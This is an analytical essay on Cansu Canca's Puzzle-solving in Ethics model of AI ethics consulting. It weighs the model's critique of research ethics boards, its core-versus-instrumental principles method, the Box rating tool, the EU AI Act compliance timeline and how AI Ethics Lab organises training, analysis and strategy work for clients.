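# The Puzzle-solving in Ethics (PiE) model of AI Ethics Lab

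## What the PiE model is and why Canca proposed it

In the Puzzle-solving in Ethics (PiE) model, ethicists join the people who design, build and deploy an AI system and solve its ethical questions with them as the work goes on. The philosopher Cansu Canca and her consultancy, AI Ethics Lab, developed the model and began using it in 2018. AI Ethics Lab's *The PiE Model* compares ethical questions to puzzles because people often do not know the right decision beforehand and have to work it out. The Lab prefers "puzzle-solving" to "problem-solving" because a puzzle need not be a danger, and the Lab gives the good a system could do the same weight as the harm. It sells the model as four services, which range from staff training to the analysis of a single product.

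Canca holds a doctorate in philosophy and specialises in applied ethics, the branch that deals with practical decisions. She came to AI from medicine and public health. The speaker's note for *PiE Model* (2021), a talk she gave at Louisiana State University, lists earlier posts at the University of Hong Kong, the World Health Organization and Harvard's law, medical and public health schools. AI Ethics Lab says it started in 2017. Canca still directs it and also heads responsible AI practice at Northeastern University in Boston.

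In a March 2026 podcast interview, Building AI Boston's *The Ethical AI Puzzle with guest Cansu Canca*, Canca traced the idea to her years in health. Officials facing an epidemic cannot wait for the best possible analysis, so they act on what they know and correct themselves later. She saw developers in the same position and wanted a way to treat their ethical questions seriously without taking years over them. Few people in industry had heard of AI ethics at the time, so when she first approached companies, she had to explain what the term meant.

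### The system she wanted to replace

Canca made her case in *A New Model For AI Ethics In R&D*, which Forbes published on 27 March 2019. It criticizes the system of ethics review that biomedical research had built up over decades. A researcher who wants to run a study on human beings usually has to submit the plan to a research ethics board, a committee that can approve it, refuse it or send it back for changes. These boards arose in response to abuses committed from the Second World War to the 1970s. The United States has about 2,300 of them, called institutional review boards, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office.

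Boards work from principles. The best-known American statement of them is the Belmont Report of 1979, which names three. Bioethicists commonly use a list of four, which comes from a textbook by the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: respect for autonomy (people's informed and voluntary decisions about their own lives), beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Canca attributes all four to the Belmont Report, but this error doesn't affect her argument, because neither list settles which principle takes priority when two conflict.

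In the late 2010s AI had its own scandals, including facial recognition that showed racial bias and hiring software that marked women down. Companies, professional societies and universities responded by drafting principles and setting up ethics boards. Canca's main example is AI4People, a European expert forum that reduced 47 proposed principles to five, which then informed draft guidelines for the European Commission. Four of the five were the bioethics principles, and the fifth was explicability, roughly the demand that people be able to understand a system and hold someone accountable for it. Canca does not count explicability as a principle in its own right because it matters only as a means to the other four.

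### The argument of 2019

In the Forbes article, Canca first argues that a list of principles, however long, collects the concerns that matter but doesn't resolve the conflicts between them. Canca imagines a life-saving diagnostic tool that needs large amounts of personal data. Respect for autonomy would require the developers to ask every person for consent, while beneficence would require them to finish the tool as fast as possible to help the sick, even if that means skipping consent. The principles aren't ranked, so a board with nothing else to go on cannot decide between them.

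Canca also objects to the boards themselves, which are distant from the researchers they judge and hold nearly all the power. Researchers typically cannot appeal a decision or ask another authority to review it. This arrangement implies that researchers cannot be trusted, and the boards focus on blocking what they consider unethical. Canca calls this ethics policing. She argues that AI ethics was copying both the principles and the boards, perhaps only because nobody had an alternative to offer, even though they had worked badly in the field they came from.

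Her alternative is ethics integration. Developers constantly make ethical choices, whether or not they notice, and most are everyday matters that a team has to settle under time pressure during product development. Canca therefore wants ethicists on project teams, as employees or consultants, to catch ethical questions early and help answer them. She also wants developers to learn enough ethical reasoning to spot these questions, and companies to have policies for the recurring ones. She is confident this can work because, in her view, applied ethics offers tools developed over some two thousand years, and most ethical problems in AI are not new to the field.

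The complaint about lists is correct, but it doesn't fully support the article's argument. It counts only against a board that relies on principles alone, and defenders of review deny that good boards do so. According to *Ethics and the ethnography of medical research in Africa*, a well-functioning board uses principles in a scholarly, skilful way to reach a balanced view of each study. Moving the ethicist from the committee to the project team does not rank the principles either, so the ethicist on the diagnostic project still has to choose between consent and speed. A method for weighing the particular case would help, and a board could use it too.

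### Are ethics boards as bad as that?

Independent work supports Canca on several points. *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity* confirms that boards can in effect veto research. According to *Beyond Research Ethics*, which deals with research between neuroscience and computing, approval in advance can encourage a tick-box mentality, and researchers may come to see ethics as a job they can hand to a specialist. It also points out that board members decide based on what they already know, which may not cover the study they are reviewing. That problem is likely to be worse for a new technology.

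Her description of boards as unchecked also fits the American record fairly well. The federal Office for Human Research Protections told GAO that it aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. The Food and Drug Administration averaged 133 a year between 2010 and 2021, which is still few for some 2,300 boards. Neither agency had ever assessed how well the boards protect people, partly because no validated measure exists. The health department has since gathered experts to discuss possible measures but has not adopted a new one, so neither Canca nor anyone else can show whether the boards work.

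Other parts of the picture are exaggerated. Reviewers weigh the researcher's wish to produce knowledge as well as the rights of the people under study, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only want to block research. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* reports that complaints about paperwork and inconsistent decisions are common, but few people dispute that some review is necessary. Canca offers no evidence about appeals, and the rules for them differ between countries.

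The most developed defence comes from three Oxford ethicists, Sheehan, Dunn and Sahan (2017), in *In defence of governance*. They write about social research rather than AI, but their argument carries over. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a given study should go ahead: the researcher asserts a right to proceed, a funder sees little benefit, an outsider thinks the risks too high. Since no principle settles the dispute, what makes a decision legitimate is a fair procedure, and the decision has to come before the study starts. They ask four things of the procedure:

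- The board publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- Its reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant.
- Researchers can challenge a decision, and the board can revise it in the light of new evidence.
- Someone makes sure that the board meets the other three conditions.

A board of the kind Canca describes would fail this test as well. The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Sheehan and colleagues concede that critics are right to object when regulators impose the medical model on a field it does not fit, which is almost exactly Canca's complaint about transplanting that model. But Canca wants to leave the board behind, and they want to repair it. They would let it use templates for recurring issues and, where research cannot wait for a meeting, appoint a deputy on the spot who works with the researchers and reports back. This deputy would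 be much like the ethicist on Canca's project team, but would answer to the board. According to *Response to Sheehan et al's 'In defence of governance'* (2018), a reply in the same journal, their defence misrepresents some of the main criticisms and does not answer them.

The Forbes article doesn't address the main point of dispute, which is whom the ethicist answers to. Distance from the researchers is a fault if it means ignorance of their work, but it also allows a board to say no. The bioethicists Lemmens and Elliott (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, argued that for-profit boards have a conflict of interest because their clients are the sponsors whose studies they review, and that the conflict is most dangerous where a sponsor can shop around for a friendlier board. They added that academic committees have conflicts too. A company that hires an ethics consultancy is in much the same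 position as those sponsors. It pays for the advice, can ignore it, and can hire someone else next time.

### No neutral systems, and better products

In the 2026 interview Canca relied on two further premises. One is that no AI system is free of values. Somebody decides whether a system should maximise engagement or accuracy, or how far it should protect privacy, and each choice trades one good against another. If the developers do not make the choice deliberately, it is made by default or by someone else. In an earlier *Q&A* with Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, she gave the example of services that rank jobs, courses or credit cards. Such rankings depend on judgements about what is worth showing to whom, and a person may never learn of a well-paid job that the system classed as unsuitable for them.

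This premise is hard to deny in its modest form. Designing a system to optimise something involves a judgement about what is worth optimising. This rules out a company's claim to be doing only mathematics, but it does not mean that every such choice is difficult or that an ethicist should have a say in all of them.

The other premise is that ethical work usually improves the product. Canca gives the example of a bank that wants a model to decide on loans and aims to find every customer who qualifies. But its past data carry racial and gender bias and contain nothing about groups that never had access to a bank. A model trained on those data turns away people who would have repaid, so fixing the unfairness brings the bank good customers it was missing. Canca applies the same reasoning to hiring software that passes over the best candidate because she is a woman, and to facial recognition that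 keeps failing on women and people of colour. She told Building AI Boston that she rarely has to argue against a company's own interest.

The loan example works because the bank and the rejected applicant want the same thing, but many other cases are different. An insurer whose model wrongly rejects valid claims saves money, at least until customers or regulators notice. A platform that maximises engagement may earn more from a user it is harming. A police force that buys more accurate facial recognition gets a better product, but still has to decide whether it should scan the crowd. Canca supports her claim with examples but no figures, so it is unclear how often ethics and profit coincide.

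Later in the same interview, while explaining why universities should lead in this field, Canca conceded that ethics does not necessarily come first for businesses, however good the financial argument for it. She had been blunter to Context, saying that companies' incentive still comes from regulation and from how the market sees them, and that most treat ethics as a branch of public relations. In an article by Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, the researcher Sanna Ali likewise thought it unlikely that technology companies would stop putting frequent product releases first. These remarks suggest a limit to ethics integration. An ethicist on the team can improve a product if its makers want to improve it, but when the ethical answer costs money, the model gives the ethicist only arguments and not the power to stop the launch, which a board has.

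### Compliance since the EU AI Act

Outside power over AI companies has grown since 2019, above all through the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Much of it does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards for them were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the position in December 2026:

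| Duty | Start |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation and social scoring | February 2025; sexual deepfakes without consent and child abuse material, 2 December 2026 |
| Support for the AI literacy of staff | February 2025; the 2026 regulation softened the wording |
| Rules for providers of general-purpose models | August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| Transparency rules | August 2026, with some extensions to 2 December 2026 |
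| Rules for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment | December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2028 |

Makers of the most advanced general-purpose models must therefore already assess and reduce those models' systemic risks. The European Commission can demand changes, order a withdrawal or fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Lenders that use AI to judge creditworthiness, such as Canca's bank, will also have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, as the law firm Freshfields explains, but only from December 2027.

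The European Commission's *Article 27* sets out what goes into that assessment. Before first using the system, the bank must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system could affect, what harm they risk, how people will oversee it, and what the bank will do if things go wrong. The bank then reports the results to a public authority. The article does not require the bank to wait for that authority's approval before launch, so this is not policing in Canca's sense. It also does not specify whether a fair model should equalise outcomes between groups or treat every applicant by the same rule, which is the kind of question Canca calls a puzzle. A bank could use the PiE model to answer it and put the answer in its assessment.

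It could also just fill in the form. The EU's AI Office has to draw up a questionnaire for this purpose, with an automated tool, and Canca has long warned about organisations that want a checklist so that they can get on with innovation. The contrast between compliance and puzzle-solving matters less for banned practices, because the law has already settled what a company must do. In other cases, compliance and puzzle-solving are less opposed than they appear in the Forbes article. Canca believes that regulation is one of the few things that make companies take ethics seriously. If she is right, demand for ethicists on project teams may depend on the compliance regime she set out to replace.

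## How the model tells an easy ethical question from a hard one

In the PiE model, an ethical puzzle is a question about the right thing to do that somebody has to work out for the case at hand. According to AI Ethics Lab, such puzzles arise when a technology enters a new area of life, as when wearable devices began to serve medical purposes. Ethical puzzles include questions about whose lives a product could improve as well as whom it could hurt.

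Developers make too many ethical choices to consult a philosopher about each one, so the model needs a way to identify the ones that deserve it. Canca (2020) offered one in *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles*, an article in Communications of the ACM. Organisations had by then published more than 100 sets of AI principles, and Canca thought that most were too vague to guide anyone and that they mixed up ends and means.

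A core principle protects something valuable for its own sake. Canca lists three: respect for autonomy, beneficence (which for her includes avoiding harm as well as doing good) and justice. An instrumental principle matters because it serves a core principle. Nobody values a system merely for being transparent. Transparency is useful because it lets people understand and audit the systems that affect them, which protects their autonomy and helps to keep those systems just. With that distinction in hand, the method has four steps:

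1. Sort the principles that bear on the case into core and instrumental.
2. If only instrumental principles conflict, weigh them, and replace one with another or use one to support another, whichever serves the core principles best.
3. If core principles conflict, treat the case as a real dilemma and bring in an ethics expert, who analyses it with the help of ethical theories.
4. If the analysis leaves several options equally permissible, choose between them by the organisation's stated priorities.

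Canca illustrates the second step with explainability, the demand that people be able to understand how a system reaches its results. She considers it crucial for the software that some courts use to estimate risk in bail and parole decisions, because the judge and the defendant need to engage with the estimate and because errors and biases are easier to find in a system that people understand. She would not give it priority in a system that optimises a car's energy use, especially if it made the system less accurate or less safe. Drivers need to know what the car will do and whether it is safe, which developers can establish by rigorous testing, and an account of the system's inner workings would add little.

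For the third step, Canca, writing in the spring of 2020, returns to the diagnostic tool from her Forbes article and its conflict between consent and speed. This time the disease is highly contagious, so any delay causes more infections, and the developers cannot completely anonymise the data. Canca says that principles cannot settle what the developers should do, and she does not offer an answer herself.

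The diagnostic case is hard because the team has no substitute for consent and privacy. If it could anonymise the data completely, it could protect patients that way, and most of the dilemma would disappear. The labels "core" and "instrumental" alone don't distinguish this case from the car, since Canca lists consent and privacy as instrumental principles, just like explainability. The practical test is whether the team can find another way to protect the core principle at stake. It is sensible to ask developers this, because they are often better placed than a philosopher to answer.

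### The Box

AI Ethics Lab built the first two steps into a rating tool called the Box. AI Ethics Lab's *What is the Box?*, the manual of June 2020, arranges twenty instrumental principles under the three core ones:

| Core principle | Instrumental principles |
|---|---|
| Respecting autonomy | Human control, transparency, explainability, information, agency, consent, privacy |
| Avoiding harm and doing good | Accuracy, reliability, security, safety, well-being, impact, efficiency |
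| Ensuring justice | Distribution of burdens and benefits, equality, non-discrimination, protecting the vulnerable, accountability, contestability |

Each instrumental principle has a slider, and a "not applicable" button switches off principles that do not matter for the product. The settings show the product's strong and weak points, which a team can compare with those of another design. The instructions are slightly inconsistent about what the sliders measure. According to the manual, they show how strongly a principle "applies" to the technology, but according to the AI Ethics Lab page that hosts the tool, they show how well the technology adheres to the principle. A system that seriously violates privacy would therefore rate high on privacy under the first reading and low under the second. The manual's example makes sense only under the second.

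In that example, a team builds an algorithm to shortlist job applicants for a technology firm. The algorithm scores each CV, and the human resources department sees only those above a threshold. The team trains it on over twenty years of the firm's hiring data. Men have always dominated the firm's leadership, so the team hides each applicant's gender from the algorithm.

The Lab gives this design low scores for transparency, explainability and human control, because neither the applicants nor the department can tell how the system works or where it fails. Well-being and impact get average scores. The scores for justice are low because the system offers no appeal, nobody is accountable for its decisions, and the historical data are probably biased against women. The manual says that hiding gender is unlikely to solve this, but doesn't explain why. The usual explanation is that a CV contains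 many other traces of gender, such as a women's college or a break to raise children. An algorithm that learns to imitate past decisions can use those traces to reproduce the bias in them.

The example shows how the Box stops a team from thinking that one precaution has settled the matter. It also exposes a gap in the method. Canca's rule is to call in an expert when two core principles clash, which leaves out conflicts within a single principle. To repair the algorithm, the firm could try to give equally qualified men and women the same score, or it could adjust the scores to make up for opportunities that women were denied earlier. Both are demands of justice, and they can conflict. Canca acknowledges in a footnote that justice covers several competing ideas, among them equal treatment, equal opportunity and protection of the worst off. Beneficence has the same problem, because Canca has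 merged doing good and avoiding harm into one principle, and the two conflict when a medical tool helps most patients but injures a few.

The opportunities in the Lab's definition also get less attention than the risks. Canca writes that core principles reveal an ethical challenge when an action disrespects autonomy, inflicts harm or discriminates. Failing to build a useful product does none of these, so this test misses the lost opportunity. The Box has sliders for well-being and impact, but they only rate existing designs.

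### Counting the published principles

The Box is part of an online toolbox, the Dynamics of AI Principles, which the Lab launched in February 2020. Users can find sets of principles on a map, filter them by date, region or type of organisation, and compare their contents. *A Guide to the Dynamics of AI Principles* (AI Ethics Lab, 2020) reports that when the Lab sorted the principles under the core ones, about 25–30% concerned autonomy, 32–34% harm and benefit, and 36–41% justice. The ranges come from dividing the documents in different ways, by region or by type of publisher. An earlier version of the guide (AI Ethics Lab, 2020) gave 33–36% for harm and benefit and 36–42% for justice.

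Canca concludes that the published documents give the three core principles similar weight. Counting mentions cannot quite establish this, because an organisation may mention a principle often and still sacrifice it first. The balance also depends on how the Lab sorted the principles. Its website lists explicability under every heading, transparency under three and privacy under two. In a 2019 survey, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena went by the principles' names and found a much less even balance. Heuser, Steil and Salloch (2025) point out in *AI Ethics beyond Principles* that transparency, justice, non-maleficence and responsibility dominated that survey, with freedom and autonomy far behind. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents. Autonomy catches up if much of that transparency counts towards it, as it does in the Lab's sorting.

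Sorting a list of principles under the core ones is more useful for finding what the list leaves out. In its guide, the Lab demonstrates this with Google Duplex, a telephone assistant announced in May 2018 that made appointments in natural-sounding speech. The Lab sorts Google's seven AI principles under the core ones and finds only privacy under autonomy. It then works out what each of the seven would mean for Duplex, from preventing scams to understanding different ways of speaking. Finally, it asks what else the core principles require and adds that people should know they are talking to a machine, that the system should not deceive them, and that such calls could erode social trust. The deception had caused the public outcry, and the Lab considers the mistake "completely avoidable".

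That may be so, but the Lab did the exercise after the outcry. It also wrongly dates Google's principles to March 2018 and blames Google for neglecting the issue after publishing them. Google published them in June, a month after it announced Duplex.

### Is privacy only a means?

Canca holds that people value privacy to the extent that it protects autonomy and other intrinsic values. Some cases make this doubtful. Suppose an employee of an email company reads a stranger's messages, tells nobody and does nothing with the information. The stranger never finds out, comes to no harm and makes the same decisions as before. Many people would still say the employee has wronged the stranger. Canca could reply that the employee failed to respect the stranger's autonomy. But then privacy would be part of respecting autonomy rather than a means to it, so a team could not simply replace it with another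 means.

Several other entries in the Box raise the same difficulty. Utilitarians regard well-being as the only thing good in itself, and avoiding discrimination is surely part of justice rather than a way of bringing it about. The Lab's guide partly allows for this by calling many principles "mere explications" of the core ones, but it also describes instrumental principles as interchangeable. Testing can replace explainability in a car, but avoiding discrimination has no such substitute, since a better appeals process cannot make up for discriminating against women.

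Canca's own work on search engines shows why this matters. *Did You Find It on the Internet?* discusses which pictures a search for "professor" should return. Women held 42% of tenured and tenure-track posts in the United States, but made up only about 20–22% of the pictures in 2021. Accuracy would require the real proportion, equality might require half, and user agency might favour whatever people click on most. All three are instrumental principles in the Box, so under the guide's rule a conflict between them is not a dilemma. Canca nevertheless treats it as a dilemma that principles cannot resolve. She is right, because each of the three stands for a different core principle here and none can replace the others.

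Others who have tried to sort principles this way have had similar trouble. *Principles for pandemics*, on the ethical guidance that professional bodies in England and Wales issued during Covid-19, considers dividing its thirteen principles into substantive and operational ones. It says this would raise "vexed questions" about which is which, since earlier guidance on pandemic flu seemed to treat even respect as operational. INTERPOL's *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation*, part of a toolkit for police forces that the Lab helped to develop, keeps the distinction between core and instrumental principles but has five core ones, including lawfulness and good governance, which both look like means by Canca's definition. Sorting is still useful, but a team can misclassify a principle and mistake a hard question for an easy one.

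### What the expert can add

Canca supports her claim that principles cannot settle hard cases by citing *A Critique of Principlism*, a 1990 article by the philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, who used "principlism" as their name for Beauchamp and Childress's approach. *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics* (Annoni, 2026) reconstructs the dispute. In Clouser and Gert's view, a genuine moral principle is shorthand for a whole theory. Someone who is unsure what Mill's principle of utility requires can consult utilitarianism. The four principles have no such theory behind them, so they offer "a guide only when no guide is needed". They are chapter headings for things to think about, taken from philosophers who disagree with each other: autonomy from Kant, beneficence from Mill, justice from Rawls, and non-maleficence from Gert himself.

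Clouser and Gert also warned of an "anthology syndrome", in which doctors learn a little of each theory and pick whichever appeals to them in a given case. They proposed instead a single moral system that everyone can know and apply. It separates rules against causing harm, which bind everyone, from ideals such as helping the needy, which people are encouraged but not usually required to follow. To judge a hard case, a person describes it in terms anyone could understand, then asks what would happen if everyone knew that the action was allowed in such cases.

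Canca accepts the criticism but not the remedy. Her expert uses several ethical theories, and she gives no rule for choosing among them. In the diagnostic case, a utilitarian would probably use the data and a Kantian would probably refuse. The answer a company gets may therefore depend on which one it hires, and an expert who consults both has the anthology syndrome at the level of theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* observes that members of national ethics commissions soon find they cannot reach a consensus by theory alone. An expert can still do a great deal by exposing bad arguments, finding relevant facts and ruling out options, but that is less than the "comprehensive guidance" that Canca says theories provide.

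Beauchamp and Childress replied that they had never meant to offer a complete theory. In their view, people make a principle more precise as they apply it, drawing on their intuitions, the law and shared moral norms, and these judgements become consistent over time. Annoni thinks this explains where the principles get their content but not why anyone should trust the result, since the people applying them may favour themselves. He is not satisfied with the critics' position either, because doctors have professional duties to help that no general account of morality contains. Heuser and colleagues, following the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, note that AI developers lack the common aims, the duties to clients and the long professional history that doctors have. The professional norms that help give the four principles their content in medicine are therefore mostly missing in AI.

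Gert's system would not necessarily settle the diagnostic case either. If some people would want everyone to know that developers may use health data without consent in an epidemic, and others would not, the system classes the conduct as controversial. Canca similarly allows that analysis can leave more than one permissible answer. The word "puzzle" doesn't fit this well, because a crossword or a jigsaw has one predetermined solution. A design brief would be a closer comparison, because several proposals may meet it even though many fail.

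### Who decides what is left

When several options remain, Canca lets the organisation choose by its own principles. She therefore sees a reason for a company to publish its principles even when they resemble everyone else's, since they can show whether it puts individual autonomy or harm reduction first. This approach has some merit, because somebody has to decide, and a company that has announced its priorities beforehand will find it harder to change them to suit each product.

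The people who bear the consequences of a company's priorities are often outside the company. If the makers of the diagnostic tool rank speed above consent, patients lose control of their records without having had a say in the ranking. Annoni raises a similar objection to principlism: a doctor who weighs the principles by herself is both advocate and judge in her own case. A company also has a financial interest. Limiting the choice to permissible options gives some protection, but someone paid by the company decides which options are permissible. Canca's piece on search engines points to a better arrangement, in which expert analyses feed a public debate about the trade-offs and that debate informs the people who decide. Her 2020 article does not require this. A company's own priorities are a reasonable tie-breaker when the people affected know about them and can go elsewhere, but someone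 awaiting bail cannot choose another court's software.

### Checklists and technical rules

The PiE model is framed in opposition to checklists, yet Canca calls the Box a checklist and says that sorted principles can become an "operational checklist". These positions are compatible if the list is used to start an inquiry rather than settle it. The manual calls the Box "only the start of an ethics analysis", and the guide warns that its points give no conclusive guidance. Harris takes a similar view in *In praise of unprincipled ethics*. He finds the four principles useful as a checklist for newcomers to bioethics but thinks the field would become sterile if everyone in it worked that way.

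Nothing in the Box makes a team go further, though, and a busy team might well stop there. The team also rates its own product and can switch off an inconvenient principle by marking it "not applicable", so an ethicist has to read and question the ratings as a safeguard.

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, the media scholar Luke Munn (2022) argues that AI principles are too vague to mean much, that the industry and the education system around them largely ignore ethics, and that nobody enforces them. Attempts to operationalise the principles do not help, in his view, because they turn contested social concepts into technical rules. A company can define "fair" to fit a product it has already designed. Munn cites Canca's article twice as an example of such attempts but never discusses her proposal. His objection does not describe it accurately, because she does not turn fairness into a formula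 and she reserves the hardest conflicts for human analysis. The objection applies better to the sliders, which people use to rate "equality" even though they may not agree on what equality is.

Defenders of ethical guidelines have published replies to Munn. They say a principle can be operationalised without a technical solution, as long as the requirement is clear enough for a person to tell whether a team has met it. A broad word like fairness can even be an advantage, because certain reasonable measures of fairness cannot all hold at once when two groups differ in how often they have some trait and no system can predict that trait perfectly. A good guideline then requires developers to choose one measure and tell users which they chose. The defenders add that law and certification should handle enforcement. This is a fair answer on the meaning of principles, and it suggests an easy improvement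 to the Box. Teams could write down the definition behind each rating.

It is a weaker response to Munn's evidence about behaviour. He cites a 2018 experiment in which McNamara and colleagues told software engineering students and professional developers to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics. Their decisions did not differ discernibly from a control group's. The Box requires more of its users than a code does, because they have to apply each principle to their own product, but neither the manual nor the guide reports a test of whether that changes what they build.

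## How the work is organised inside a company

The Box is a small part of what AI Ethics Lab does for a client. The Lab sells training, analysis and strategy, and starts with an assessment called the roadmap, which helps the client decide what to do first.

For the roadmap, the Lab's staff look at the company's procedures and guidelines to judge what strategy it needs. They look at its current and planned projects to see which need analysis, and at its culture and skills to see whom to train. The client gets an action plan that ranks these tasks. The Lab also asks leaders how they plan to move from "sporadic ethics concerns" to a lasting ability to solve ethical problems.

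A company new to AI ethics probably needs such a survey. But the Lab is judging whether the client needs services that the Lab itself sells, and its description of the roadmap includes no measure of readiness that a client could check independently. A careful client might ask someone else to read the plan before buying the Lab's other services.

### Training

The Lab trains developers, executives and the people who will use AI systems in their jobs. In workshops, seminars and structured discussions, they learn the main ethical theories, the problems typical of their field and how to detect those problems. Canca calls trained developers "first responders" because they are best placed to notice a problem while they work on a project. She thinks mathematically minded people can learn ethical reasoning through logic, which they already know.

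*A New Model For AI Ethics In R&D* uses an AI health coach as its main example. The coach continuously collects a person's health information from wearable devices, social media and home assistants, asks about their values, weaknesses and goals, and advises them on how to live healthily. A trained developer should notice that insurers and employers would also want these data and may not care about the user's interests. The developer should also see that a tool designed to change behaviour could manipulate people, and that it may make more mistakes about groups poorly represented in its training data.

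The developer's position matters. Suppose, for example, that a routine test finds that users exercise most when the coach tells them their children will be disappointed if they don't. An ethicist would probably hear about this only if the developer who ran the test thought it worth mentioning.

Some industry professionals studied in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) had identified bias but felt unable to act, because they expected resistance or because leaders had dismissed their concerns before. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports emotional and moral fatigue among people who raise ethical issues at work. Women and members of racial minorities felt particular strain when colleagues implicitly expected them to speak for inclusion. The study recommends making ethical discussion part of the normal workflow so that less depends on individual advocates. This supports Canca's plan to put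 ethicists on project teams. It also suggests that if a company buys only the training, its first responders may have nobody to refer problems to.

### Analysis

In an analysis, the Lab's ethicists examine one product or project. They begin with the Box, which gives them a list of ethical risks and opportunities. They can then set out the options in each dilemma and hold puzzle-solving sessions with developers or managers to find new options. They use sessions on user experience to look for puzzles that arise from the product, and handover sessions to prepare the people who will deploy it. The Lab marks only the Box evaluation as required, so a client can buy an analysis without the puzzle-solving sessions.

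For the health coach, Canca lists questions that the ethicist and the team would have to settle:

- How should the company ask for consent, so that users make an informed decision about using the coach as well as about sharing their data?
- How should the team balance individual preferences against public health?
- How can the coach nudge people, that is, steer their choices without removing any option, so that it helps them with poor motivation but respects their autonomy?

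Canca doesn't answer these questions, so the answers here are only illustrations. The team could ask for consent to each source of data separately, so that a user can share step counts but not social media posts, and ask again before using the data for a new purpose. If a user with a fever asks for a gym plan, the coach could advise staying at home without reporting the user to the gym. The team could also allow only nudges that would still work if the coach explained them. This rule would allow a bedtime reminder but probably exclude a message that plays on a parent's guilt.

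Hard cases would remain. A smoker might ask the coach to shame him whenever he buys cigarettes, then beg it to stop a week later. Canca's rule of calling in an expert when two core principles conflict would not apply, because a single principle, respect for autonomy, supports both requests. An ethicist already working with the team would be more likely to notice the problem.

### Who is responsible

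Canca argues that developers cannot be fully responsible for ethical problems because they are not experts in ethics. She says ethicists should help developers catch these problems and should also clarify and solve them as well as they can. The two groups learn from each other this way, she adds. AI Ethics Lab likewise teaches developers to handle some issues themselves but says that complex ones require expert analysis.

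This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it does not settle who is to blame when things go wrong. A team that releases a manipulative health coach wrongs its users even if nobody on the team has studied ethics. The Forbes article also gives no rule for when the ethicist and the company disagree.

Developers may also leave ethical thinking to the specialist. Tigard (2025), in *Collaborative, Customized, and Integrated AI Ethics*, quotes a seminar participant who complained that ethics becomes somebody else's job when companies keep it separate from development. Training is the PiE model's main protection against this, which is another reason not to buy an analysis without it.

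### Strategy

Some questions recur across projects, and a single team cannot settle them for the whole company. The strategy service addresses these questions through what the Lab calls playbook, process and people. The Lab helps the company identify its values, derive principles from them and collect example cases from its field. It sets up procedures for applying the principles and recording decisions, which later teams can use as precedents. It also trains ethics officers and team leads and creates an ethics strategy board.

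Canca designed the model as an alternative to ethics boards, but it includes a board of its own. This board's job is to keep the strategy responsive to the company's needs, and the Lab does not describe it as approving or blocking projects.

In the health coach example, the policy question is whether the company will sell the product to aggressive businesses or oppressive governments that could use the data against individuals. Even if the developers handled consent and nudging perfectly, the sales department could still sell the coach to a government that wants to know who is pregnant. One illustrative policy would be to refuse customers who want data about identifiable users and to require the board's advice on every sale to a government. Canca's other examples of policy questions concern work for the military and police, and the release of research that others could use to do harm.

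Canca wants a company to avoid deep inconsistencies, whatever it decides on such questions. Precedents help with that, but they can also preserve a mistake, because a team in a hurry may copy an earlier decision without asking whether it was a good one.

### Revising decisions

To deal with mistakes, Canca recommends treating ethical decisions like products. She told Building AI Boston that a team should monitor the results of a decision, revise it if things go badly, and preferably publish its approach so that others can correct it. By contrast, she said, most companies still have a committee of five meet every two months and write a one-page policy that basically tells people to "be good".

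Her reason is that ethical questions about AI change with the technology. For example, the health coach's team might choose its nudges carefully but learn only after launch that reminders about food harm users with eating disorders.

Revision works best for decisions that a company can undo. It can switch off a harmful reminder the same day, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a user's medical history to an insurer. Canca does not rely on later correction alone, and according to Northeastern University's *Setting a Foundation for Responsible AI in Healthcare*, she warns that fixing ethical problems after deployment costs more and works less well.

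The Lab's services fit her advice on early action better than her advice on monitoring. The Lab points out that ethical issues can arise even when a company updates a product, but its list of services includes no scheduled check after launch. Publication may also be difficult, since clients often want to keep their product decisions confidential.

### Three related approaches

The approach most similar to the PiE model is embedded ethics, which researchers proposed for medical AI. According to the summary in *Embedded ethics*, ethicists should work with the development team throughout, and should state which ethical theories they use and why these suit the project. *Crossing the principle–practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (Corrêa, Santos and colleagues, 2024) proposes a service that combines questionnaires with an outside board. The 3D model, which two philosophers at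 Northeastern University London published in 2025, gives developers questions to ask while they design, develop and deploy a system.

| Approach | Who looks for ethical issues | Who works out the answer | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiE model | Trained developers and ethicists | Ethicists with the team; company policy for recurring questions | Options for the product, policies and precedents |
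| Embedded ethics | An ethicist in regular contact with the team | Ethicist and team together | Continuing analysis and advice |
| Ethical problem-solving | Developers, by filling in questionnaires | An outside board | Ratings and recommendations |
| 3D model | Developers, by asking set questions | Developers | A decision at each stage, preferably in writing |

Supporters of embedding an ethicist in the development team want regular meetings from the beginning, because a team that calls an ethicist only when it sees a problem will miss other problems. Their example is Jeantine Lunshof, an ethicist who worked for years at Harvard's Wyss Institute, where she attended lab meetings and helped draft research protocols. They also want the team to agree in advance on who makes decisions and how to handle disagreements. Canca's article leaves both questions open.

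The two approaches now overlap in practice. Tigard describes embedded ethics as part of the work of Northeastern's Responsible AI Practice, which Canca directs. He assures developers that "we're not here to police you", which closely resembles the Lab's own wording. He prefers partnerships that last for months to the usual arrangement, in which a company pays for outside advice, receives recommendations and moves on. A client that buys a single analysis from the Lab could end up with the arrangement he criticises.

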